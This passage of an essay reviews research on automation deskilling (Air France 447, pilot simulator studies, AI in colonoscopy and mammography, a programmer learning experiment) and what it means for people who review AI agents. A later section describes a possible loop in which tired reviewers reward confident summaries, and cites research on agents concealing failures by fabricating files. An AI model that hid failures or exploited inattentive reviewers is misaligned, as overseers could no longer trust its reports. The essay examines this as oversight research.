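| About 1 minute 37 seconds | The captain returned, with the aircraft falling at about 10,000 feet a minute |
| 4 minutes 23 seconds | The aircraft hit the sea, killing everyone on board |

The accident resulted from how the crew responded to a brief sensor fault. All three speed displays were correct and consistent again about a minute after the autopilot disconnected. When the BEA simulated the first 50 seconds or so without the pilot's inputs, the aircraft gradually rolled to one side, but its altitude and the angle of its nose changed little.

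### What the cockpit told the crew

The aircraft's computers had detected that the speed readings disagreed, but they displayed no message about it to the crew. The fault screen listed only the consequences, such as the loss of the autopilot and automatic thrust, and its messages replaced one another quickly. One message gave a maximum speed but no minimum, which may have led the crew to think the danger was flying too fast. An escalation packet has the same flaw if it lists everything an agent has stopped doing but leaves out why.

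The cockpit warnings made things worse. An alert for leaving the assigned altitude sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the continuous stall warning. The stall warning was a synthetic voice and a chirping noise, and the main display showed no matching symbol once the computers had lost the speed limits.

The computers also silenced the stall warning when the measured speed fell below 60 knots, because they treated the readings of the wings' angle as invalid, even though the aircraft was deep in a stall. Lowering the nose was the right response, but it made the readings valid again and restarted the warning. At least twice, the pilot responded to the restarted warning by raising the nose, and the warning stopped.

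The flight director, a pair of bars that show a pilot where to steer, may also have encouraged him to climb. The bars disappeared and came back several times, and for part of the flight they indicated a climb. The procedure for unreliable airspeed is to switch the flight director off, but the crew never did.

The captain's return was a second hand-over, and he received even less information. He was like a reviewer who sees the current state of a case but none of its history. The aircraft was at about 35,000 feet, close to its altitude when he left, and the stall warning stopped at about the time he came in. The co-pilots told him that they had lost control and had "tried everything". BEA concluded that he would have needed to ask them for the sequence of events, and there was no time.

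### What the crew had practised

Pilots have a procedure for flying without reliable speed readings. They switch off the automatic systems, set the nose angle and thrust to values they know by heart, and then look up more exact values in a table. Both co-pilots on flight 447 had practised this procedure in a simulator in the six months before the flight. Neither called for it during the flight, although both said aloud that something was wrong with the speeds.

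Airlines taught the procedure for low altitude, where the main danger is hitting the ground, and the simulator session had produced none of the fault messages that filled the screen over the Atlantic. The co-pilots had also trained for stalls at low altitude, in sessions where they expected the warning and had prepared their response. An aircraft at cruising height flies much closer to a stall, so the pilot has to move the controls gently, but neither co-pilot had trained to fly by hand at that height.

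Routine flying did not fill the gap. In the six months before the accident, the pilot flying had logged 368 hours but only 16 landings. The autopilot flew the cruise, so most of those hours gave him practice in supervising it.

The co-pilots seem never to have learned to hand-fly an airliner at high altitude, because the autopilot had always done it. This is not quite deskilling, which is the loss of a skill someone once had. Bainbridge's argument covers both problems, but people who never had the skill need to be taught it, not just given the refresher that would help someone whose skill has faded.

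### Separating the two causes

The BEA studied 13 earlier flights on which Airbus A330s or A340s had lost reliable speed readings in cruise. These flights help to separate the effects of bad information from those of lack of skill, because their crews faced similar confusion. The autopilot disconnected on every flight. Four crews did not recognise that their speeds were unreliable, and the BEA found no sign that any crew had applied the procedure for unreliable speeds. The stall warning sounded on nine flights, and almost all the crews who heard it thought it irrelevant.

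Yet all 13 crews kept control. Apart from a few deliberate descents, their altitude varied by no more than about 1,000 feet, and they all got the autopilot back. In these cases, poor information alone did not bring an aircraft down. On Flight 447, the pilot flying also raised the nose sharply and kept it up.

The instruments the crew needed to stop the climb were also working. The monitoring pilot saw from them that the aircraft was climbing and several times asked the pilot flying to descend, who lowered the nose, but not enough. In the first 46 seconds, handling and teamwork seem to have mattered more than missing information. Misleading information did more damage afterwards, when it hid the stall from three pilots who might otherwise have recognised it. By then it may have been too late, since the BEA thought only a very determined crew with a good understanding of the situation could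 perhaps have recovered.

The comparison is limited because it covers only the 13 flights for which the BEA could get data, and the faults differed in how long they lasted and what displays they produced. A clear message about the speeds might also have helped less than it seems. Some crews on other flights were certain their speeds were wrong, so they saw no point in a procedure for doubtful speeds.

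The BEA addressed both causes in its recommendations. It asked European regulators to require regular practice in hand-flying an aircraft close to a stall, including at high altitude. It also asked European and American regulators to consider an instrument that shows pilots the angle at which the wings meet the air.

The industry also missed a warning in the 13 flights. Airbus, Air France and the regulators knew that ice could block the probes, and they relied on the procedure to keep the risk acceptable. Crews were not using it, but because they had landed safely, nobody did anything about it. A company that examines only the escalations that end badly could likewise overlook reviewers who never open the evidence.

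### Sixteen pilots without their computers

One accident can't show how common such weaknesses are. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 working Boeing 747 pilots in a NASA simulator. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 flying hours. Each flew with different amounts of automation, alongside a co-pilot who carried out instructions but offered no advice.

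The researchers distinguished hand-flying (reading the instruments and moving the controls) from the thinking that goes with it, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position, remembering what comes next and noticing faulty instruments. They had reason to expect a difference, because in a 1971 study, trainees who had stopped flying for four months kept most of their hand-flying skill but lost much of their skill at these thinking tasks.

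All 16 pilots had learned to fly on basic instruments and to navigate by radio beacon. Only two still practised at least sometimes with all the aids off, and none practised navigating by beacon without the computer's route available. The table shows some of the errors they made without the automation.

| Task | Errors |
|---|---|
| Hand-flying an arrival: staying on course | 1 in 48 |
| Hand-flying an arrival: holding the assigned speed | 7 in 48 |
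| Hand-flying an arrival: holding the assigned altitude | 5 in 48 |
| Navigating: setting the final approach course | 4 in 16 |
| Navigating: identifying the point at which to abandon the landing | 7 in 16 |
| Navigating: flying the right heading afterwards | 6 in 16 |

During the arrival, pilots did not make significantly more errors flying by hand than with the autopilot, although 16 pilots are too few to reveal a small difference. Their hand-flying was weaker in the busy minutes after an abandoned landing. In one of the two hand-flown conditions, they missed 12 of 32 speed targets.

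Navigation was worse, and only one pilot completed the arrival, approach and abandoned landing without a navigation error. The pilots still knew how to use the equipment, since 15 of the 16 tuned the radio beacon correctly, but they lost track of the flight. Four of them read the next altitude from the chart, said it aloud and then failed to descend to it. Casner told Inside Science that building and updating a mental picture of the flight is "flat-out intellectual work".

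The researchers also secretly disabled the system that normally warns pilots of instrument failures, then made instruments fail. The pilots found it easier to notice a fault than to work out what it meant. When the altimeter lagged, every pilot remarked that something was wrong, but only 11 checked the other altimeters in the cockpit, and 12 strayed more than 300 feet from their altitude.

The last failure resembled flight 447. The researchers blocked the system that measures airspeed, so every speed display was wrong in the same way. Fifteen of the 16 pilots slowed down enough to trigger the stall warning, which shakes the control column on this aircraft. Fourteen responded to the first warning by lowering the nose, as they should, but only five added thrust. Half the pilots had the problem under control after at most two warnings, while the rest triggered between four and 13.

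It is encouraging that pilots in the simulator lowered the nose, in contrast with flight 447. A shaking control column may be harder to ignore than a spoken warning, and these pilots had far more experience than the Air France co-pilots. They also knew they were in a simulator, where a surprise is less alarming.

### What pilots thought about while monitoring

About every two minutes during normal flying, an experimenter asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the task at hand, the flight more generally or something else. They were thinking about something else 20% of the time with the autopilot on, compared with 7% when they flew by hand without the flight director.

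Pilots whose minds wandered more did not fly worse by hand, but they made more navigation errors (correlation 0.56). They also triggered more stall warnings when the speed displays failed (correlation 0.76).

Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots can preserve their thinking skills by following what the computer does and checking it, and that pilots who let their minds wander lose them. If so, supervising a machine would be a form of practice. But a correlation of 0.56 among 16 people is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8. A pilot whose mind wanders may also miss a descent because of inattention rather than lost skill. The researchers did not test the same pilots earlier in their careers or compare them with pilots of less automated aircraft, so the study is stronger evidence of weak performance than of decline.

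Pilots who said they practised dealing with puzzling instrument readings in their airline's regular training handled the three failures no better than the other pilots. The researchers suspect that airlines rehearse a few familiar failures, and that pilots learn to recognise these without getting better at diagnosing new ones.

### Steady automation and missed failures

A person with the necessary skill can still fail to notice that the automation has made a mistake. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) studied this with volunteers performing a simplified flying task. The volunteers steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges and corrected faults. Sometimes the system missed a fault, and they had to catch it.

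The system was equally reliable throughout for some volunteers and alternated between more and less reliable periods for others. Volunteers caught about 33% of the faults the system missed when its reliability was constant and about 82% when it varied. People seem to learn that they can stop watching a system that behaves the same way all the time.

The effect depended on the volunteers having other tasks. When they only had to watch the gauges, they caught failures very efficiently, whether or not reliability varied. In the busier version, they probably missed failures because they were attending to the tasks that visibly needed it, not because they had forgotten how to read a gauge.

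Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, tested whether briefly returning a task to people helps them notice later automation failures. Volunteers worked for three half-hour sessions while automation monitored the gauges. In the middle of the second session, some of them had to monitor the gauges themselves for ten minutes before the automation resumed. In one group everyone got the task back, and in another it depended on how well each person had been monitoring. Both methods improved detection of later failures.

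Ten minutes is too short to rebuild a difficult skill, so the benefit probably came from renewed attention. The experiment lasted an hour and a half, so it can't show whether the improvement would survive a working week. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* found the same inattention in experts and beginners, and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it.

### Does more automation make failures worse?

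If automation both helps people and dulls them, more of it should help more when it works and do more harm when it fails. Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014) tested this in *Human performance consequences of stages and levels of automation* by combining the results of 18 experiments. They ranked systems by degree of automation, from those that only collect information, to those that interpret it, to those that choose an action or carry it out.

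Higher degrees of automation improved performance in routine conditions but worsened both performance and situation awareness when the automation failed. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls harder. The harm was most likely once a system moved from interpreting information to choosing actions. This fits the fact-checking experiment, in which people were harmed by a wrong verdict but not by quotations.

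The trade-off can still favour more automation. Suppose a more automated system saves $1 on every case it handles properly but makes each failure $100 more expensive, because the person in charge is slower to catch it. If f is the share of cases in which it fails, the extra automation pays for itself when

1 × (1 − f) > 100 × f

which means f must be below about 1%. A company can estimate the routine saving in a few weeks. It may wait years for enough failures to estimate the other side.

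Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) dispute that the effect matters in real workplaces. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, they point out that most of the evidence comes from simple laboratory tasks. They studied licensed operators in a realistic simulator of a nuclear control room and did not find the effect. Professional operators work in teams, with long training and written procedures, and any of these might limit the harm from a failure.

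In *Absence of DOA Effect but No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020) replied that this was not a proper test. The lumberjack effect concerns what happens when people depend on automation and the automation itself then fails. If a pump breaks and the automation handles it, more automation should help. An experiment must also make people depend more on the more automated system before its failure can reveal a drawback.

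The objection still has some force, because a plant manager can't tell from an average over laboratory tasks how large the effect will be among professionals. The reply also doesn't make the control-room result evidence for the trade-off. Flight 447 shows that a trained crew with a written procedure can fail badly after automation disconnects, but we can't conclude from one accident that a less automated aircraft would have been safer.

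### From pilots to reviewers

Casner and colleagues' distinction probably matters a great deal for people who review AI agents, because reviewing is almost entirely the kind of work that suffered most in the simulator. A clerk who judges a disputed refund has to remember the policy, follow what has happened and notice when two facts don't fit. The job has none of the well-drilled hand movements that pilots kept. This is only an analogy, and studies of endoscopists and programmers give more direct evidence about skill in other kinds of work.

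The finding on divided attention supports the idea that specialist supervisors at Taobao would notice trouble sooner than workers in mixed roles. But the volunteers who did well with a single task only watched gauges, and their sessions were short. Bainbridge's half-hour limit on attention makes it doubtful that specialists would stay alert for a whole shift.

People who review AI agents' decisions mostly don't face the time pressure that pilots do, because designers can often give an agent a safe way to wait, which an aircraft in flight doesn't have. The crew of flight 447 had 46 seconds between the autopilot disconnecting and the continuous stall warning, and they had to keep flying while they thought. The captain had no time to ask what had already been tried, but a clerk can ask what an agent has tried while a refund stays on hold. Even the Waymo car in Austin had safely stopped before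 it requested help.

Airlines regularly put pilots through simulator sessions and checks, an advantage most reviewers lack. Each of the Air France co-pilots had completed several in the year before the accident. A refund clerk may never face a test after the first weeks in the job, so a reviewer's skill could fade further before anyone notices. Regular practice would not be enough, though, if the cases were as predictable as the co-pilots' exercises.

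An autopilot sounds an alarm when it disconnects, so the crew knows it has stopped flying the plane. An AI agent that is confidently wrong may not escalate at all, as happened with the fraud investigator. Its supervisor would then have to find the errors unprompted. The volunteers watching the engine gauges had to do this too, and they missed about two-thirds of the automation's failures when its reliability was constant.

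## Endoscopists and programmers tested without AI

Casner and colleagues tested the Boeing 747 pilots only once, so they could not tell whether the pilots had got worse. Showing that people have lost a skill requires a measurement from before they used the automation. Four Polish clinics had one for doctors who look for growths in the bowel. After AI became routine, those doctors found fewer growths when working without it than they had before. An experiment with programmers studied the related risk that people who learn a job with AI never acquire the skill.

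### Colonoscopies before and after AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist passes a camera through the bowel. Some of the growths the doctor finds and removes are adenomas, which can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. The AI tool at the Polish clinics marks possible growths on the video screen, while the doctor still steers the camera and decides what to remove.

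*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025, The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology) compared colonoscopies performed without AI in about the three months before and the three months after the AI tool arrived in late 2021. The 19 endoscopists had an average of 27.6 years' experience, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

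Before the AI tool arrived, the endoscopists found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, on days when the tool was off, they found them in 145 of 648 (22.4%), a fall of 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjusting for patients' age, sex and alarm symptoms such as bleeding, the researchers estimated that the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower (odds ratio 0.69).

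Doctors found advanced adenomas, the ones most likely to become cancer, at about the same rate before and after (0.062 and 0.063 per colonoscopy). They found cancer in six patients before and eight after. These numbers are too small to rule out a change that would matter to patients, but there is no sign that doctors began missing the most dangerous growths.

### Other explanations for the fall

Doctors at these clinics could not reserve the AI for difficult patients, because during a trial the date determined whether it was used. This removes one source of bias from the later period, but the main comparison is between that period and an earlier one, and other things changed between the two.

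In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, pointed out that the number of colonoscopies nearly doubled, from 795 to 1,382, counting those with AI. Tired or hurried doctors might find fewer growths. But the rise came mainly from Poland suspending its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the clinics take more patients from their waiting lists. The study counted only diagnostic colonoscopies, so diagnostic patients may partly have replaced screening patients, and the doctors' total workload may have grown much less than the number of colonoscopies in the study.

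The suspension may matter more because of who the extra patients were. The later patients were slightly younger, which lowers the expected detection rate, and more of them were men, which raises it. The researchers adjusted for age and sex but did not know why more than a third of patients in each period had come for a colonoscopy.

The results from days with AI are another reason for doubt. Budzyń and colleagues cite a review of 20 randomized trials in which AI raised the detection rate by 8.1 points. If the doctors and patients had stayed the same, the rate should have risen from 28.4% before the tool arrived to around 36% with AI, but it fell to 25.3%. Perhaps the doctors had become less careful both with and without AI, and the AI made up for only part of it. Or perhaps the later patients had fewer adenomas to find.

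The fall was also uneven. The rate for the five female endoscopists fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the rate for the 14 men fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, and the men's fall could be due to chance. Rates fell most at the clinics where they had been highest at the start. Some of this may be regression to the mean, in which a group that was lucky in one period tends to do closer to average in the next. That could explain why rates fell more for some doctors or clinics than for others, but it is a weaker explanation for a fall at all four clinics.

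Even if AI caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost a skill. Osmani doubted that people with decades of experience could lose one in three months, and suggested that they might have changed their habits instead. The researchers similarly suspect that doctors who rely on AI become less motivated and less focused when they work without it. They cite a small experiment in which endoscopists moved their eyes less when AI was marking growths for them. A doctor who gets used to waiting for the marks might search less thoroughly when there are none. The effect on patients would be the same, but a doctor could correct a habit much faster than rebuild a lost skill.

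In a letter published under the same title as the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) prefer the term "skill reallocation". They argue that when a tool reliably does part of a job, people practise that part less and focus more on other parts, such as exposing hidden areas of the bowel. They consider this harmless as long as hospitals preserve the skills that doctors need when the tool is missing or wrong. The idea is reasonable, but they go too far in treating the Polish results as proof of reallocation, because the study did not measure whether the doctors had got better at anything else.

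The Polish researchers became more cautious. Soon after publication, Budzyń and Romańczyk told GI & Hepatology News that the results pointed to "a genuine change in behavior". In their reply to the letters in December 2025, they and a co-author called the work "hypothesis-generating" and wanted better studies to establish whether the effect was real.

### Contrary results from Norway and Japan

One such study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, June 2026), followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study.

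The Norwegian team counted colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one growth of 5 millimetres or more, so its rates are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, while it was in use on other days | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% | not tested |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | not tested | 27.2% |
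| Norway, 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | not tested | 36.3% |

The experienced Norwegian doctors did about as well after they stopped using AI as before they started. The margin of error allows for a fall to about 23%, but not for one quite as large as the Polish estimate. The less experienced doctors found more with AI. Their results without it were about the same at the end as at the start, after adjustment for differences between patients.

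Both studies could be right. Pedersen and colleagues tested doctors after the AI had been taken away for good, whereas the Polish doctors alternated between days with and without it. If AI encourages doctors to wait for its marks, that habit might fade once the marks stop. The Norwegian measure also leaves out growths under 5 millimetres, and the Polish doctors may have been missing mostly small ones.

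A temporary effect would still matter to a company that uses AI agents, because its staff don't get months away from the agent before handling an escalation. A refund clerk might see the agent settle dozens of cases correctly in the morning and then have to judge one without reliable help in the afternoon, which is closer to the arrangement in the Polish study.

A Japanese study came nearer to that arrangement and lasted much longer. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed a hospital that had installed AI in half of its examination rooms, so doctors worked both with and without it for three years. The study analysed 4,712 colonoscopies, and *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) gives the number of endoscopists as 53. Detection without AI did not decline. Doctors who had started with high detection rates continued to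 improve, and the others showed no clear change. But the study had no group of doctors who never used AI, so three years of ordinary experience could have hidden a loss of skill.

A stable detection rate can also hide a change in what doctors find. Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, noticed that the Japanese doctors had found more invasive cancers without AI than with it, and suggested that AI distracts them with trivial growths. The *Reply to Henry and East* gives the numbers as 31 without AI and 16 with it. It adds that these cancers averaged about two centimetres across, so doctors should hardly have needed AI to see them, and that the two groups of patients probably differed in some way the researchers had not measured.

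The evidence that AI makes experienced endoscopists worse is therefore thin. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, found direct evidence of lost clinical skill in only one study, the Polish one. One study is a weak basis for the headline on Lenharo (2026), *Is AI ruining our skills?*, which describes the early results as "not good". Still, Lenharo reports a survey of American health workers in which 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses feared losing skills by relying too much on AI.

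### Programmers learning an unfamiliar library

The evidence on learning is easier to interpret because it comes from a randomized experiment. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, recruited 52 programmers who used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a library (a package of ready-made code) for doing several things at once. Shen did the research on a fellowship at Anthropic, where Tamkin works. Anthropic sells a coding agent, so it had little to gain from an unfavourable result.

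The programmers had up to 35 minutes for two tasks. In one, they wrote a timer that printed every passing second while other parts of the program ran. In the other, they retrieved records and handled missing ones. Everyone had instructions and could search the web. Half also had a chat assistant running on GPT-4o, which is now an old model but could write the complete solution to both tasks. Then everyone took a quiz without AI.

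The group with AI scored about 50% on the quiz, and the group without it about 65%. The paper and Anthropic's summary both give the gap as 17%, but the reported difference of 4.15 points out of 27 is about 15 percentage points. With so few people, the true gap could plausibly be from about 4 to 27 percentage points. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, which could be due to chance. However, four people without AI ran out of time on the second task, while nobody with AI did.

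The gap was widest on debugging questions, which asked people to find what was wrong with a piece of code and why, and narrowest on questions about what a piece of code does. Shen and Tamkin had not planned this comparison, but they have a sensible explanation. The typical programmer without AI ran into three errors during the tasks and had to fix them, while the typical programmer with AI ran into one. Debugging is also the skill a reviewer most needs when an agent has written the code.

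Not everyone with AI did badly. The researchers watched screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had worked:

| How people used the AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
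| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Began with questions, then had it write everything | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it find or check for errors | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |

The 12 people in the first three rows averaged about 69%, slightly more than the group without AI. The people in the last row spent the longest on the task and learned the least, so time spent was not a reliable sign of learning.

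These groups are tiny, and people chose how to use the AI. Those who asked about concepts may already have been more curious or more capable, and might have scored well however they worked. The habits in the table are worth testing, but the table doesn't show that a programmer who adopted one would learn more.

The quiz also came right after the tasks, so it didn't measure what people would remember a month later or how well they would know Trio after a year of use. The participants had no job that depended on learning it. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to harm learning more than their chat assistant did, because agents require even less from the person. That seems likely for someone who accepts whatever the agent produces, but the experiment didn't test agents.

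### Losing a skill and never learning it

The Polish endoscopists had been finding adenomas for decades, while the programmers had never used Trio. Both groups might perform poorly without AI, but only the endoscopists could have lost a skill. The Air France co-pilots were like the programmers, because they had never learned to hand-fly at high altitude.

The difference affects how a company could discover the problem. It can compare an experienced clerk's decisions with the same clerk's decisions from two years ago, but a clerk hired after the company adopted the agent has no such record. The company would have to compare the new clerk with people who learned the job without an agent, and after enough years it may not employ any.

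In the Norwegian trial, the less experienced doctors' unaided results did not get worse, but one might have expected more than a year of practice to improve them. Without a comparison group of similar doctors who trained without AI, the trial can't show whether the tool slowed their learning.

A new clerk's daily output may not reveal the problem either, because two people can produce equally good work with AI even if only one of them could do it alone. In *When the Scaffold Stays On*, Yao (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a programming practice site that doesn't enforce any limit on AI, and checked which of them qualified for two supervised contests that ban it. The data were consistent with people qualifying if they used AI alongside practice and failing to qualify if they used it instead of practice. People choose how to practise, so this doesn't prove that AI caused the difference.

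*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) makes a broader version of this argument. In current data on AI use, it is much easier to see people applying skills they already have than acquiring new ones. The paper's concern is that if AI were eroding learning on a large scale, existing data would be slow to reveal it, though it doesn't claim that this is already happening.

### Better with AI and worse without it

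The strongest evidence that AI can still benefit the work itself comes from a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*. The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or to screening with AI. The AI sent low-risk mammograms to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two, and marked suspicious areas for them.

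Radiologists with AI found 80.5% of the cancers, while two radiologists without it found 73.8%. False alarms were equally rare in both groups. An earlier analysis found that AI also cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%, according to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026).

The benefit to patients may be smaller than the detection figures suggest. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer women were diagnosed between screenings, a difference that could be due to chance. Many of the extra cancers would therefore probably not have been diagnosed before the next screening, though finding them early may still have helped.

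The trial did not test how well the radiologists read mammograms without AI afterwards. They might have become worse at reading without AI even as their results with it improved. For most screening this would hardly matter, because the AI is nearly always available. According to ecancer, the radiologists were moderately to highly experienced, so the trial provides little evidence about people who learn to read mammograms with AI from the start.

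It matters much more for escalated cases, where the agent's answer is least reliable and the reviewer has to notice when it is wrong. In Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, even very experienced radiologists were bad at noticing the AI's mistakes.

A company can also miss the loss if it looks only at overall results. Suppose a shop receives 1,000 refund requests, 900 easy and 100 hard. As in the earlier example, a clerk gets 98% of the easy ones and 70% of the hard ones right. The shop then gives the easy ones to an agent that is right 99% of the time, and the clerk's accuracy on the hard ones falls by 6 points, a figure borrowed from the Polish study for illustration.

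| | Clerk decides everything | Agent decides the easy cases |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes on easy cases | 18 | 9 |
| Mistakes on hard cases | 30 | 36 |
| All mistakes | 48 | 45 |
| Cost, at $20 per easy mistake and $100 per hard one | $3,360 | $3,780 |

The shop makes fewer mistakes than before, so a manager watching the error rate would be pleased. But the mistakes now cost $420 more because more of them are on the hard cases. The clerk's saved time might still be worth more than that, but the shop would need to track accuracy on escalated cases separately to know what it was paying for that time.

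### Why reviewers of AI agents are still untested

None of these studies followed people who review an agent's decisions. The endoscopists still did every examination themselves, with AI adding marks to the screen. A clerk whose agent handles the easy refunds stops doing them, and so might lose skill at ordinary cases faster than the endoscopists did. The clerk also gets far more practice with difficult refunds, which could improve their judgment of those. The colonoscopy studies can't show which effect would be stronger.

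The programmers' work was closer to what agents do, but their experiment took about an hour. Workers in the Taobao experiment did supervise an agent, but the experiment lasted only 17 days and did not test their skills.

A direct test would randomly assign some clerks to handle only escalations and others to keep deciding all kinds of refunds. Both groups would judge the same set of refunds without the agent at the start and every few months afterward. The second group is essential because clerks may improve with experience or get worse for reasons unrelated to AI, such as a heavier workload. The test would need refunds with known correct answers, which are hardest to find among the disputed cases that agents escalate. The company would also have to keep the same agent throughout the study, since a better one would escalate different cases.

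Keeping AI out of the test could be difficult. In the first trial run of Shen and Tamkin's experiment, 35% of the people assigned to work without AI used it anyway. In the second, about 25% did so despite stricter warnings. The researchers solved the problem by switching to another recruitment platform and checking screen recordings. If a company tested its clerks' refund decisions without supervision, some clerks might use chatbots, and the results would not show how well they decide on their own.

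## Proposals for keeping reviewers able to judge

Companies already assign people to review agents, but nobody has followed these reviewers long enough to see whether their judgement declines. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) expect that it will and propose more than 20 ways to prevent it. Their position paper argues from other people's research and reports no experiment. Mitchell and Ghosh work at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and Passi co-wrote the studies of developers and of the fruit-fly laboratory. Some of the proposals are only ideas, but airports have used one of them, planted test cases, for decades.

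### How overseeing an agent could wear down the overseer

Mitchell and colleagues conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". Someone who uses an agent has to get their own task done and also check the agent's work. The agent produces more text than anyone can read, so the person relies on shortcuts, such as trusting a fluent explanation. They also do less of the underlying work, so they gradually lose the skill they need to recognise mistakes.

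The claim about attention has the best support, because people in Anthropic's experiment caught fewer dangerous commands after answering many prompts.

The claim about skill has much less evidence. Mitchell and colleagues cite the Polish colonoscopy study, which found a decline, but experienced doctors in Norway and Japan showed none. The paper also cites early evidence that people who wrote essays with a language model had weaker brain connectivity, but this doesn't show that they would miss a wrong refund. Neither the doctors nor the essay writers were overseeing an agent, so these studies can't show that overseeing one erodes skill.

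### Careless approvals as training data

The most original part of the argument is that tired reviewers could also make the agent worse. Companies commonly train models on human feedback and judge agents partly by how often users reject their work. If tired reviewers approve whatever reads smoothly, training could reward smooth writing over work that stands up to scrutiny. The next version of the agent would then produce more confident summaries and simpler plans, which would make careful review even less likely.

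Some invented numbers show when this would happen. Suppose an agent can describe its work either fully, including anything that went wrong, or in a short, confident summary. Alert reviewers approve 80% of the full descriptions but only 50% of the short ones, because they want to know more. Tired reviewers approve 95% of the short ones but only 70% of the full ones, because any mention of a problem makes some of them stop. If t is the share of reviewers who are tired, the short summary wins more approvals when

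0.95 × t + 0.50 × (1 − t) > 0.70 × t + 0.80 × (1 − t)

which means t must be above about 55%. Below that, training on approvals favours the full description. Above it, training favours the short summary, and if short summaries make more reviewers careless, t rises further.

Parts of this loop have some support. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which users preferred and trusted models that agreed with them too readily. They also cite research in which agents concealed failures, for example by fabricating files, and they worry that an agent could learn which failures its overseer is unlikely to notice. But they cite no case in which approvals from tired reviewers made a model harder to review, and they call the loop "potential".

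It may weaken as companies increasingly train models on feedback from other models. Mitchell and colleagues take this trend as a reason to doubt that human feedback will keep agents in check, but the trend also reduces the influence of careless human approvals.

A developer could test the loop by training one copy of a model on approvals from the first ten minutes of review sessions and another on approvals given after an hour. Rested reviewers would then look for the same planted errors in both copies' work. If they caught fewer in the work of the copy trained on late approvals, that would be evidence that the loop exists.

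### Fewer requests, breaks and shifts

The simplest way to save reviewers' attention is to ask them to review less often. Mitchell and colleagues recommend setting limits within which an agent may act alone and leaving routine checks to software, much as Anthropic did when it replaced most of Claude Code's prompts with a classifier. They also recommend batching, in which the agent finishes a logical piece of work before showing all its changes together.

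Seeing related changes side by side should make it easier to judge how they fit together. But a batch also gives the reviewer more to read at once, and people in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study who judged whole web tasks from traces caught only about half of the wrong answers. That study did not compare batches with single requests, so it is unclear which would help reviewers catch more errors. Batching also suits only work that somebody can undo, since an agent might delete a table hours before the reviewer sees the batch.

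The evidence for giving reviewers breaks comes from tasks that involve watching for something rare. CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter from a Swiss centre for security research, reports that performance on such tasks often falls within 30 minutes, or within five to ten if the task is very demanding. In one study it cites, airport screeners with a high workload performed worse after ten minutes. This supports short sessions for someone who answers a stream of permission prompts, but it has little bearing on a clerk who gets one escalation an hour.

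Mitchell and colleagues also propose dividing long or high-stakes runs among several reviewers, and cite the US rules that limit airline crews' working hours. Such rules address tiredness, but changing reviewers in the middle of an agent's run creates another hand-over. The new reviewer would be rested but wouldn't know what had happened so far, much like the captain of flight 447 when he returned to the cockpit. A company that uses shifts therefore also needs better escalation packets.

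### Practice without the agent

To preserve skill, Mitchell and colleagues want reviewers to do the underlying task regularly without AI, and to rotate between assisted and unassisted versions of it. They support rotation by citing the flying experiment in which a brief return to manual control helped people notice later failures, but that result is evidence about attention rather than skill.

The colonoscopy studies provide a longer, though unintended, test. The Polish doctors did almost half of their later colonoscopies without AI, so if AI caused the fall in their detection rate, frequent unaided work did not prevent it. The Japanese doctors, whose unaided detection did not decline, also worked regularly without AI. Neither study compared doctors who did a lot of unaided work with doctors who did little, so the value of unaided practice remains uncertain.

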